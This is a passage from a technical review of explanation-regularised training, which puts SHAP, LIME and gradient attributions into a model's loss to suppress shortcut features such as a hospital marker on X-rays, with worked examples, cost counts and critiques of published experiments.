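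Other impossibility results concern different goals. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one, so a ranking faithful to each model can't stay the same across them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a model unless one can assume the model is simple or robust.

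A user with a concrete question can often answer it by running the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues change the feature at random many times and look for a change in the output. This works if the model's slope is limited. Suppose the slope is at most 1, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. According to their formula, five runs detect such a dependence with a probability of at least 92% and never give a false positive. For ten features that may only matter in combination, detection with a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this search isn't practical for a whole image.

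### What an attribution penalty inherits

For training, an attribution's exact size matters much less than whether it is zero when the model ignores the feature and nonzero when the model uses it. If one method gives the marker an attribution of ½ and another gives it 1, changing λ can largely make up for the difference.

If a feature gets a large attribution only because it is bright or has sharp edges, the penalty discourages weights that may be harmless. The model may lose accuracy, or the person training it may have to choose a smaller λ, which also weakens the penalty on real shortcuts.

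The opposite error, giving zero relevance to a feature the model uses, is worse because a penalty that is already zero does not steer gradient descent away from the shortcut. In the either-or model, LRP-0 gives the marker zero relevance for every combination of on/off inputs. When the marker is present, the hidden unit is off, and when the marker is absent, the marker's input value is zero. The explanation loss would therefore be zero for the whole training set, even though the marker alone can raise the output from 0 to 1. LIME with a very narrow kernel also gives the marker zero when both features are present, but gives it 1 when the lung sign is absent. A penalty on LIME's attributions could therefore detect the shortcut if the training data include patients without the lung sign.

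Training can also make such errors more common, because gradient descent favours weights that produce small attributions, even when those attributions are wrong. The explanation loss alone therefore can't show that the penalty worked. But the mask identifies the forbidden feature, so the person training the model can change that feature and measure the effect on the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

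## How does an attribution become part of the loss?

The easiest attribution to put in a loss is the input gradient, because the software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives. Ross and colleagues add this explanation loss to the cross-entropy:

λ · Σₙ Σᵢ ( mₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ ln pₙₖ )²

Here n runs over the training examples, i over the features and k over the classes, and pₙₖ is the probability that the model gives class k for example n. The loss penalizes only the gradients of masked features. It does not require large gradients on relevant features, because a confident model can have small gradients even on those, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

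The loss uses the log-probabilities of all classes, which the researchers found slightly more stable than using only the predicted class. With two classes, the marker's gradient in the pneumonia model is then (1 − 2p) · ½, where p is the probability of pneumonia. At (1, 1, 1), p is 0.82 and the squared gradient is 0.10. At p = ½, the squared gradient is zero, whatever the marker's weight. The penalty therefore has little effect on examples where the model is undecided, which may be most of them at the start of training.

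### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each image has a 4 × 4 grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the swatch for digit y has brightness 255 − 25y, so it is 255 for a 0 and 30 for a 9. In the test images, the brightness is random.

On Decoy MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing. On ordinary MNIST, it reached 98% in training and 96% in testing. When the masks covered the swatches and λ was 1,000, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose to the level of ordinary MNIST. This shows that the penalty can work, but the conditions were easy because the masks were exact, the shortcut covered 16 pixels, and the digit itself was enough to classify the image.

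Training may not require a mask for every image. In another test, small coloured images followed two rules at once, and the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Providing corner masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some masked images.

The researchers also tried training without human masks. They trained a network, masked the features with the largest gradients, and trained again. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored accuracy on the test images, although networks from some later repetitions relied on the swatches again. A person still has to inspect the resulting models and decide which one uses the right features.

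### Choosing λ when the validation data share the shortcut

People usually choose a setting such as λ by training with several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data (examples held out from training). This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the network trained without a penalty had a higher training accuracy than the network trained on images without swatches. It would probably also have the highest accuracy on validation images with the same swatches, which would lead to choosing λ = 0.

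Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the explanation loss, multiplied by λ, is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their test, accuracy on data without the shortcut was highest in that range, and a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference. With a much larger λ, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

This is a sensible starting point, but the evidence comes from small networks and simple data. The value of λ also doesn't carry over to other set-ups. For example, rescaling pixel brightness from 0–255 to 0–1 makes every input gradient 255 times as large, so λ has to shrink by a factor of about 65,000 to have the same effect.

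Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, choose the λ with the lowest explanation loss among those that keep accuracy within 10% of the unpenalised model's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%. This 10% tolerance limits the loss of accuracy, but it is a poor guide when the data contain the shortcut, because a model that rightly stops using the shortcut also loses accuracy on those data. If somebody can edit the forbidden feature, a better test is to randomise it in the validation examples and choose the λ with the highest accuracy there.

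### Five kinds of explanation loss

Explanation losses can serve purposes other than suppressing masked features. The table gives five options for a single example, where sᵢ = abs(aᵢ)/Σ abs(aⱼ) is feature i's share of the total attribution. The last two columns apply each loss to the pneumonia model's SHAP values at (1, 1, 1), which are (½, ½, ½) with the marker's current weight and (½, ½, 0) with that weight set to zero.

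| Aim | Explanation loss | Marker weight ½ | Marker weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress masked features | Σ (mᵢ · aᵢ)² | 0.25 | 0 |
| Match a target map t | average of abs(sᵢ − tᵢ), with t = (½, ½, 0) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Concentrate attributions | entropy, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Smooth attributions | Σ abs(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ), as if the features were neighbouring pixels | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keep attributions stable | average of abs(aᵢ − a′ᵢ), where a′ belongs to the same patient without a marker | 0.17 | 0 |

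When the model stops using the marker, the smoothness loss rises and the entropy falls. But the entropy would fall further, to zero, if the model used the marker alone. Only suppression and target matching include information about which features are forbidden, so the other losses suit different goals.

Features can also be suppressed by degree. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) replaces the binary mask mᵢ with the standard deviation of the error in measuring feature i, so that a model relies less on unreliable measurements.

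Target matching is common for text, where people mark the words that justify a label. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, train sentiment classifiers this way. When they use attention weights as attributions, the target gives every marked word an equal share and all other words zero. Matching a target constrains the model more than suppression does. With the target (½, ½, 0), a pneumonia model that relied only on x₁ would incur a loss even though it ignored the marker.

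Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, uses the entropy of SHAP values to make a model rely on fewer features. Erion and colleagues do the same with the Gini coefficient, which is high when a few features have most of the attribution. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025), on forecasting household energy use, instead pulls the entropy H towards a chosen value α with the loss (H − α)². Wang and colleagues, whose networks output Shapley values along with their predictions, suggest spreading attributions out by penalising the largest one, so that a model does not depend too much on a single sensor that someone could tamper with.

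For images, Erion and colleagues' smoothness loss compares each pixel's attribution with those of its horizontal and vertical neighbours. For genetic data, they use Σ Wᵢⱼ(āᵢ − āⱼ)², where āᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution and Wᵢⱼ is large when genes i and j have related functions.

Saadallah also includes a stability loss, meant to keep the SHAP values of similar examples close together, but the formula covers all pairs of examples, not only similar ones. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Two examples that differ in a feature therefore get different attributions whenever the model uses that feature, so the loss pushes every weight towards zero, including the weights of useful features.

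### A weighted sum or a constraint

Adding λ times the explanation loss does not set a limit on the attributions. The alternative is to minimise the task loss subject to a bound:

explanation loss ≤ b

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the two forms side by side and note that a finite λ may not enforce the bound. For example, suppose the marker's weight is w, the task loss is (w − ½)² and the explanation loss is w². Their weighted sum is smallest at w = ½/(1 + λ), which is 0.05 at λ = 9 and is not zero for any finite λ. The bound w² ≤ 0.0025 gives w = 0.05 without a search for the right λ.

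In a neural network, Lagrangian relaxation can approximate the constraint by raising λ during training while the explanation loss is above b and lowering it while the loss is below b. Ferreira and colleagues use this method. To find a realistic b, they first train the classifier on the explanation loss alone to see how low that loss can go.

Constrained training can reach a much lower explanation loss than a weighted sum. With attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, the lowest explanation loss reached was 0.032. The weighted sum, with λ chosen because it gave a low classification loss, ended at 0.064, while the constrained version ended at 0.033. A penalty that fails to change a model's behaviour may therefore have been too weak.

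When Ferreira and colleagues raised λ far enough for the explanation loss to reach its minimum, the cross-entropy rose. With input times gradient as the attribution, only about one constrained run in three reduced both losses.

### Differentiating a backward pass

Ordinary training takes a forward pass through the network to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the derivatives. An input gradient is the result of a backward pass, so computing how it changes with the weights requires differentiating through that backward pass and then through the forward pass that supplied its values. This is double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun described in 1992. Modern software does it automatically.

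Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the method as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth and counts each forward or backward pass through one layer as one operation. For a network with L layers, ordinary training takes 2L − 1 operations and training with an input-gradient penalty takes 5L − 2, or 19 and 48 for ten layers. In a ReLU network with a penalty on the gradient of a single logit, one of the passes is unnecessary, so training takes 4L − 1 operations. Penalising the gradients of all C classes separately multiplies the work for the penalty by about C.

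That pass is unnecessary because of how ReLU works. A ReLU unit passes the gradient on unchanged when the unit is on and blocks it when the unit is off. This on/off factor is constant on each side of the switching point, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at that point, where it is undefined. The penalty can still shrink the weights along a path whose units are all on. In the pneumonia model, the marker's weight w contributes w² to the explanation loss, and the derivative 2w pushes w towards zero. But the loss provides no gradient for turning a unit on or off. Etmann shows that a penalty on a logit's gradient contributes no gradient to the biases of a ReLU network.

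The penalty also jumps whenever a unit switches. Etmann argues that this is less of a problem in practice because training averages the loss over a batch of examples, which partly evens out the jumps.

A closed gate is a more serious problem. In the either-or model, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₃), the hidden unit is off for a patient with both features, so the marker's input gradient is zero and the penalty contributes no gradient for updating the weights.

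Smooth activation functions repair this. Softplus replaces ReLU(z) with (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), a rounded version that approaches ReLU as β grows. Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which is never zero. The hidden unit of the either-or model has z = −1 at (1, 1), so the marker's gradient becomes 0.27 with β = 1 but only about 0.00005 with β = 10. The repair is therefore useful only with a small β, which makes the function noticeably different from the ReLU network's.

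Researchers have also replaced ReLU with softplus for other purposes. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes a search for slightly altered images with very different attributions. The search needs derivatives of the attributions, so the researchers run it on a softplus version of the network, then test the images on the original ReLU version. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses softplus in trained networks, without retraining them, to measure interactions between features. According to *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a smaller softplus β makes attributions more robust to small changes in the input.

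LRP also requires a backward pass. *Auto-encoders* (2014) considers quantities that a network computes backward, layer by layer, with factors that depend on the weights and on how active each unit is. It proves that finding their derivatives with respect to the weights takes about as much computation as one forward and two backward passes. LRP-ε is one of these quantities when we write it as the input times a modified gradient.

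Unlike the plain ReLU gate, LRP-ε's factor a/(a + ε) changes with the unit's output a. Its derivative is ε/(a + ε)², so the biases of active units receive a gradient, though an uneven one. With ε = 0.01, the derivative is about 0.01 for a unit with output 1 and 25 for a unit with output 0.01, so barely active units can dominate the training step. Inactive units still contribute nothing.

A loss can also avoid derivatives of derivatives. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that generate a separate linear formula for each input. The loss measures how well that formula also predicts the model's output at a nearby point. This needs only model outputs and avoids the instability and heavy computation of exact derivatives.

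### Differentiating LIME and SHAP

LIME can look impossible to differentiate, because it fits a second model to the outputs of the first. Wang, Zhang and Lim say that LIME's coefficients cannot be expressed in terms of the model's weights, and they use integrated gradients for training instead. That is too pessimistic for the version of LIME in their own paper, which uses ridge regression (least squares plus a penalty on large coefficients). Once LIME has drawn its altered copies, the coefficients are

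a = (ZᵀΠZ + ρI)⁻¹ ZᵀΠ y

where Z records which components each copy keeps, Π contains the kernel weights, ρ is the strength of the ridge penalty, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the model's outputs. Everything to the left of y depends only on the copies. Each attribution is therefore a fixed weighted sum of model outputs, and its derivative is the same weighted sum of the outputs' derivatives.

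For the pneumonia model with the widest kernel, all eight copies and ρ = 0, the marker's coefficient is the average output of the four copies with the marker minus the average output of the four without it:

(1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 − (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = ½

KernelSHAP works the same way, because its two constraints are also linear in the outputs. Neither method needs double backpropagation, and both avoid the problem with ReLU gates, since altered copies can switch units on and off. But both use many copies, and each copy requires its own forward and backward pass. Wang, Zhang and Lim's other objection, that LIME takes too much computation to run for every training example, is therefore sound.

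*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) fits a linear model to a network's outputs around each training example and differentiates through the fit at every training step. The loss is the error of the fit, so training makes the network easier to approximate and does not suppress particular features. A version that needs less computation alters one randomly chosen feature at a time.

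The original LIME is harder to use in a loss because it selects K components before the final fit. As the model's weights change, a component can enter or leave the selection, which makes its coefficient jump. While a component is left out, its coefficient and the derivative of that coefficient are both zero. When LIME drops the marker from the pneumonia model's explanation, as it can with K = 2, a penalty on the marker's coefficient has no effect on the weights. It is therefore better to keep all the components during training.

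Decision trees pose a different problem because the choice of which feature to split on, and where, is discrete and has no derivative. If a tree's structure is fixed, its SHAP values are linear in the numbers at its leaves, so one could differentiate with respect to those. Saadallah adds losses based on TreeSHAP to LightGBM, which builds a model by adding one decision tree after another. Each new tree is normally fitted using the derivative of the loss with respect to the current predictions. Saadallah says that training minimises the combined loss but gives no derivative for the SHAP terms, so it's unclear how they influence the trees. They could still help to choose between finished models.

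### Squaring a noisy attribution

Sampling creates a less obvious problem. Suppose a method returns an estimate â that equals the true attribution a on average and has variance V. The average of its square is then

E[â²] = a² + V

so a penalty on squared estimates is also a penalty on their variance. Averaging k independent samples before squaring reduces the extra term to V/k.

Erion and colleagues' expected gradients method, for example, averages integrated gradients over many references drawn from the training data. Each sample uses one random reference x′ and one random point on the path from x′ to the input, and multiplies the gradient there by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In the either-or model, with the reference fixed at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), the marker's gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so a single sample is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The true attribution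 is ½ and its square is ¼, but the average squared sample is ½.

Erion and colleagues use one sample per training step and argue this is enough because the errors average out over many examples. Averaging makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't remove V, since the average of many squares is still a² + V. Losses that use absolute values, such as their smoothness loss, have a similar bias.

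When the goal is to suppress a feature, the extra term is often harmless. If the model ignores the marker, every expected-gradients sample for the marker is zero, so the penalty still reaches zero for the right model. The extra term can even help, as with the earlier model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Both of its Shapley values are 0 at (1, 1), but an estimate from one random order per step is either 1 or −1. The square is always 1, so the penalty detects a dependence that the exact value would hide.

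KernelSHAP is riskier, because its regression can shift errors from one feature to another. For example, if the marker's weight in the pneumonia model is already zero, KernelSHAP might sample only two coalitions, one with just x₁ and one with just x₂. Both outputs are 0, so the lung signs get 0 each. Because the attributions must add up to 1, the marker gets 1. Training would then penalize the permitted interaction between the lung signs. Real implementations sample far more coalitions, which reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

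Multiplying two independent estimates removes the bias:

E[â₁ · â₂] = a²

In the either-or example, the product is 1 only when both samples are 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average is the correct ¼. This method requires either a second set of samples or half as many samples for each estimate, and individual products can be negative.

Removing the variance from a squared attribution can remove the whole penalty. Fel and colleagues penalise a network's reliance on concepts, such as the background of a photograph, that correspond to a direction in the network's intermediate values. Their penalty is the average squared attribution, where the average includes any randomness in the attribution itself. One of their attributions is the change in the output when random noise with variance σ² moves the intermediate values along the concept's direction. If the output is linear with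 slope w in that direction, the change averages zero and its average square is σ²w², so the penalty consists entirely of variance. The product of two independent estimates would average zero however strongly the model relied on the concept.

### Cost per training step

The table compares the computation needed to train on one example, measured in passes. One pass sends values once through the whole network, forward or backward. The count leaves out the work of turning passes into weight updates. The network uses ReLU, and the penalty applies to one logit unless otherwise noted. The figures for input gradients follow Etmann's counts for large L, and those for the other methods come from applying the same counting to their formulas.

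| Attribution in the loss | Passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Input gradient of one logit | 4 | 4 |
| Input gradient of the summed log-probabilities | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-ε | 5 | 5 |
| Expected gradients, k samples | 2 + 3k | 5 for one sample |
| Integrated gradients, k points on the path | 2 + 3k | 62 for 20 points, 902 for 300 |
| Ridge LIME, m copies | 2 + 2m | 2,002 for 1,000 copies |
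| KernelSHAP, m coalitions and B background examples | 2 + 2mB | 20,002 for 1,000 coalitions and 10 background examples |

Adding the two losses together before going back through the network can save one pass in the 5-pass rows for log-probabilities and LRP-ε. Erion and colleagues report that the usual recommendation for integrated gradients is 20 to 300 points. They also cite earlier work in which training on integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training, even though the derivatives went through only part of the network.

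On a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST image with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with an input gradient. At that rate, explaining all 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and less than 3 seconds with input gradients, and training goes through the images many times. Their code was not optimised, and modern hardware can process many of LIME's perturbed copies of an image at once. But the copies also fill memory, because the software has to store each one's intermediate values until the backward pass.

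Applying the penalty to only a random tenth of the examples reduces computation. LIME with 1,000 copies then takes about 200 passes per example on average, instead of 2,000. Multiplying λ by ten keeps the average penalty the same, but the training signal becomes noisier.

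## What has training with SHAP and LIME achieved?

Researchers can use SHAP and LIME in training in three ways. They can include the attributions in the loss, so that gradient descent adjusts the weights to change the attributions. They can use attributions to choose and weight the training examples. Or they can design a network that outputs attributions and adds them up to get its prediction. Most experiments have tested whether the resulting models are more accurate, more robust to noise or easier to explain, and very few have tested whether a model stops using a forbidden feature.

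### Expected gradients

Expected gradients puts a close relative of SHAP values inside the gradient at little cost. Erion and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

aᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) ]

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging over x′ removes the need to choose a single reference input. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training data, which is also what interventional SHAP values add up to.

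Changing features gradually links Shapley values to integrated gradients and expected gradients. SHAP moves each feature from its reference value to its actual value in one jump and averages the resulting change in the model's output over the possible orders of the jumps. Suppose we instead split each feature's change into a thousand small steps and shuffle all the steps together. Halfway through the shuffled list, about half of each feature's steps are done, so all features move almost in proportion. As the steps shrink, the path approaches the straight line from x′ to x, and each feature's credit becomes the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the line, times the distance the feature moves. Game theorists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value. Integrated gradients computes it for one reference input, and expected gradients averages it over many.

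For the pneumonia model with (0, 0, 0) as the only reference, the hidden unit switches on halfway along the line, so expected gradients gives ½ to each lung sign and ½ to the marker, as SHAP does. If the hidden unit is ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead, expected gradients gives the lung signs the same attributions as DeepSHAP, which differ from the exact Shapley values. SHAP and expected gradients both give zero to any feature that the model ignores, which is the most important property for a penalty.

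Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients and the input gradient in 18 tests on synthetic data. Each test changes features in the order of their attributions and measures how the output responds. Expected gradients did best in nearly all the tests, but its lead over integrated gradients was small. In one typical test, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and the input gradient 0.10. The reported p-value of 0.00007 was calculated as if the 18 tests were independent, but they all use the same data. The tests also replace features with averages or with values from other examples, which is similar to how expected gradients represents missing features.

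Training can work with a single reference per step, but attributions for evaluation needed 100 to 200 references before they stabilized.

### Smoothness, related genes and sparse health models

Erion and colleagues use the term "attribution prior" for any preference about a model's attributions that can be written as a loss. They tested three, and each one's loss contributed to the gradient used to train the model.

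The smoothness prior penalizes differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. A network could reduce this penalty by shrinking all attributions, so the researchers first divided each attribution map by its standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, they trained five networks with the prior on expected gradients, five with the same loss on input gradients and five with neither, then added random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the networks trained with expected gradients were more than twice as accurate as those trained with neither, an improvement that the input-gradient networks did not match. However, training with expected gradients lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

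That advantage depends on accepting the loss of accuracy. When the researchers chose λ to keep accuracy within 1% of the ordinary network's, clean accuracy was 92.5%, and both kinds of attribution improved robustness only slightly. On MNIST, penalising input gradients worked about as well as penalising expected gradients. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fine-tuning with the prior lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data, and to 67.4% after another quarter of a pass with λ doubled. The main comparison also omits the obvious alternative of training on noisy images.

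The experiment on gene expression is more convincing. Networks used the activity of a leukaemia patient's genes to predict how much of a drug it takes to kill half of the patient's tumour cells. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient in the test set appeared in training. After ordinary training, the researchers ran five more passes through the data, alternating between the task loss and a loss that makes the attributions of genes with related functions more similar. Over ten training runs, these networks predicted the test responses significantly better than networks with only ordinary training (p = 0.002).

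As a control, Erion and colleagues replaced the network of gene relationships with a random one that had the same number of links. The gain disappeared, which suggests that the biological information mattered and not just the extra regularisation. Applying the original gene relationships to input gradients gave no significant gain either. However, the ten runs appear to share one division of the patients, so the p-value reflects variation between training runs more than variation between groups of patients. The attributions also matched more known biological pathways, but Erion and colleagues expected this because the loss spreads credit among related genes.

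The third prior makes a model concentrate its attributions on a few features. The researchers predicted whether people in a US health survey would survive ten years, using 35 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. They drew 100 people for training and another 100 for choosing λ, tested on the rest of the 13,000, and repeated this 200 times. The prior gave a higher AUC than no regularisation, penalties on the weights and a penalty on the size of the input gradients (p < 0.0001 in each case). It also gave the sparsest models, but this is less informative because the researchers measured sparsity with the same Gini coefficient they had trained on. The repeated samples make the AUC result fairly reliable for very small training sets, where most methods overfit, but they don't show that the prior would help with thousands of patients.

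None of these experiments penalises the use of a known shortcut. The nearest evidence comes from tests of a rival method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which penalises the joint contribution of a group of features. According to Erion and colleagues, the CDEP researchers compared the methods on two versions of MNIST with planted shortcuts. CDEP did worse than both expected gradients and input gradients on the greyscale version but better than both on the coloured one. The CDEP researchers left expected gradients out of a third test, on skin-cancer images, because they found it too slow. Erion and colleagues repeated the timing while training the whole network and found expected gradients about as fast as an input-gradient penalty and faster than CDEP. The earlier difference arose because the CDEP researchers had frozen most of the network and computed part of their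 attributions in advance.

### SHAP-guided decision trees

Saadallah describes SHAP-guided LightGBM as putting SHAP values in the loss. It adds the entropy and stability penalties described earlier. The experiments cover five regression datasets, such as house prices and concrete strength, and five classification datasets, such as edible mushrooms and credit approvals. The table gives the averages. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, and R² is the share of the variation in the target that the model explains. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

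| | Standard LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: RMSE (lower is better) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Regression: R² | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Regression: SHAP entropy | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Regression: stability | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Classification: F1 | 0.9141 | 0.9207 |
| Classification: AUC | 0.9592 | 0.9641 |
| Classification: SHAP entropy | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Classification: stability | 0.8647 | 0.8604 |

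Entropy falls, which is the purpose of the entropy penalty. Stability is slightly lower on both kinds of task, so the stability penalty has no visible benefit. Saadallah writes that the guided model has higher classification stability than every baseline except LightGBM. In the paper's results, however, it beats only a single decision tree, and random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost all have higher stability.

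The gains in accuracy are small, and the tables give no error bars, so it's impossible to tell whether the gains exceed the variation between training runs. The RMSE of 11.78 is also an average over five datasets with targets in different units, so the errors total about 59. Most of that total probably comes from the diabetes dataset, which has 442 patients and a target that runs from 25 to 346, because errors above 50 are typical for it. Reducing the diabetes error by less than two points could account for the whole difference of 0.33 in the average. R², which does not depend on the units, did not change.

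The paper does not explain how the penalties are applied to the trees, so they may not be part of the gradient used in training. It also says the two penalty weights were chosen by cross-validation to minimise the combined loss. Neither penalty can be negative, so for any given model the combined loss is lowest when both weights are zero. If the weights were instead chosen for validation accuracy, the guided model had two extra settings to tune, and the standard model may have had none. A fair test would give both models the same amount of tuning and report each dataset separately.

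### Why LIME rarely enters the loss

A training loss can include LIME's coefficients, because they are differentiable once LIME has drawn its altered copies of the input, but this takes a lot of computation. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, using 1,000 copies per image would mean running the network forward and backward on 50 million copies in each pass through the data. By contrast, expected gradients adds one gradient calculation to each training step.

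Reusing the same copies for each image saves little computation. The matrix that turns the model's outputs into coefficients can then be stored, but the outputs must be recomputed after every weight update, and that takes most of the computation. Using far fewer copies would reduce it, but with fewer copies than components, many different sets of coefficients fit the outputs equally well, and ridge regression gives a set with small values. The marker's coefficient could then be small because LIME had too little data, even though the model relies on the marker.

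Most training methods that use LIME therefore run it occasionally and keep it outside the gradient.

### Turning corrections into training examples

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) uses LIME to collect corrections from a user. The algorithm picks an unlabelled example about which the model is uncertain and shows the user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. The algorithm then adds copies of the example with the same label but the irrelevant part changed, and ordinary training continues on the larger dataset. The explanation affects only the training examples, so the method works for models without useful derivatives, including decision trees.

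Suppose the metal marker appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. If a doctor marks it as irrelevant on every image, and the algorithm adds a copy of each image with the marker removed if it was present and added if it was absent, the marker appears on half of the images in each group. The best model for these data ignores the marker. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit, so if a model gives an image and its copy different logits, replacing both with their average does not increase the loss.

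If the algorithm instead sets the marker at random in each copy, the marker is still on 70% of the pneumonia images and 30% of the others with one copy per image. With nine copies per image, it is on 54% and 46%.

Here LIME reveals the problem and the altered copies repair it, so someone who already knows about the marker could make the copies without LIME. The method also fails if the explanation omits the shortcut. As shown earlier, LIME limited to two components can leave the marker out of the pneumonia model's explanation, and the doctor would then have nothing to correct. Someone must also be able to change the irrelevant part convincingly, which is hard when traces of the hospital are spread across the whole X-ray.

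Other methods combine these approaches. Erion and colleagues cite *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski et al., 2020), which combined user feedback with an input-gradient penalty and improved generalisation and users' trust. Saadallah mentions X-SHIELD, which uses explanations to choose which input features to mask during training.

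Attributions can also be used to set the weight of each training example. Reducing the weight of every example in which the marker gets a large attribution doesn't remove the shortcut. In the pneumonia model, the marker's attribution is ½ on every image that has it and 0 on every other image, so this rule reduces the weight of all marked images by the same factor. The odds of finding a marker are 9 to 1 in the pneumonia group and 1 to 9 in the other. The rule lowers both odds by the same factor, so the first is still 81 times the second. Weights based only on the inputs can't change how strongly a feature predicts the label among the examples. To weaken the shortcut, the weights must also depend on the label, for instance by giving more weight to images with pneumonia but no marker.

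### Networks that output Shapley values

Shapley Explanation Networks, by Wang, Wang and Inouye, consist of small modules that each receive only a few features. A module can calculate exact Shapley values by trying every coalition of its inputs, which takes four evaluations for two features. In the pneumonia model, one module could take both lung signs and output (½, ½), while another takes the marker and outputs ½. The prediction is the sum of these outputs. With a single layer of modules, the outputs are exact Shapley values, but with several layers they may not be. Limiting the number of features per module also limits which interactions a single layer can represent.

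ViaSHAP, the method that Alkhatib and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't need special modules. An ordinary network outputs one number φᵢ(x) for each feature and class, and the sum over the features is the prediction V(x), to which the researchers may apply a function that converts it to a probability. This makes the attributions add up correctly, but it doesn't make them Shapley values. A second loss term encourages that:

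β · E[ ( V(x_S) − V(0) − Σ φᵢ(x) )² ]

The expectation is over random coalitions S, and the sum inside it is over the features in S. The input x_S keeps those features and sets the others to their reference values. 0 denotes the reference input, and β corresponds to λ. The term compares the output for a partly masked input with the sum of the network's attributions for the unmasked features. This is the regression that KernelSHAP solves, except that a network produces the coefficients.

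This loss also affects which function the network learns. For the pneumonia model, the exact Shapley values (½, ½, ½) imply an output of ½ when only the first lung sign is present, but the actual output is 0. The average squared error over the six coalitions that the Shapley kernel samples is ⅙. No other attributions can reduce this error, but it falls to zero if the network replaces its ReLU part with ½·x₁ + ½·x₂. The same weights produce the attributions and the masked predictions, and the algorithm differentiates the whole loss, so the loss discourages interactions between features as well as inaccurate attributions.

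Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values, but their proof assumes that this loss is zero, so strictly it covers only models without interactions. For a model with fixed outputs, Lundberg and Lee's result about the Shapley kernel leads to the same conclusion without that assumption.

The researchers tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets, with β = 10 and without tuning any method. The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the best average rank by AUC, but its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. Versions built from standard layers did significantly worse than the KAN version.

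Comparing ViaSHAP with the same KAN trained without the Shapley loss is more informative. ViaSHAP had a higher AUC on 15 datasets, a lower one on six and the same on four, an advantage the researchers report as significant. The median gain was only 0.001. The average gain was 0.019, but it falls to 0.004 without one dataset, PC2, where the AUC rose from 0.458 (worse than guessing) to 0.827. The PC2 result looks fragile, because the AUC was only 0.659 when the researchers removed the function that converts the output to a probability. The experiment is good evidence that adding the Shapley loss usually doesn't reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that the loss improves it.

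The accuracy of the attributions varied more. The researchers ran KernelSHAP until it converged and measured the cosine similarity between its attributions and ViaSHAP's. With the default settings, the median similarity over the 25 datasets was 0.886, and the lowest was 0.466. A similarity of 0.886 means that, even after ViaSHAP's attributions are rescaled to fit as closely as possible, the error is about 46% of the length of the KernelSHAP vector. On PC2, where predictive accuracy had improved most, the similarity was only 0.534. Removing the conversion to probabilities raised the median to 0.978, which corresponds to an error of about 21%.

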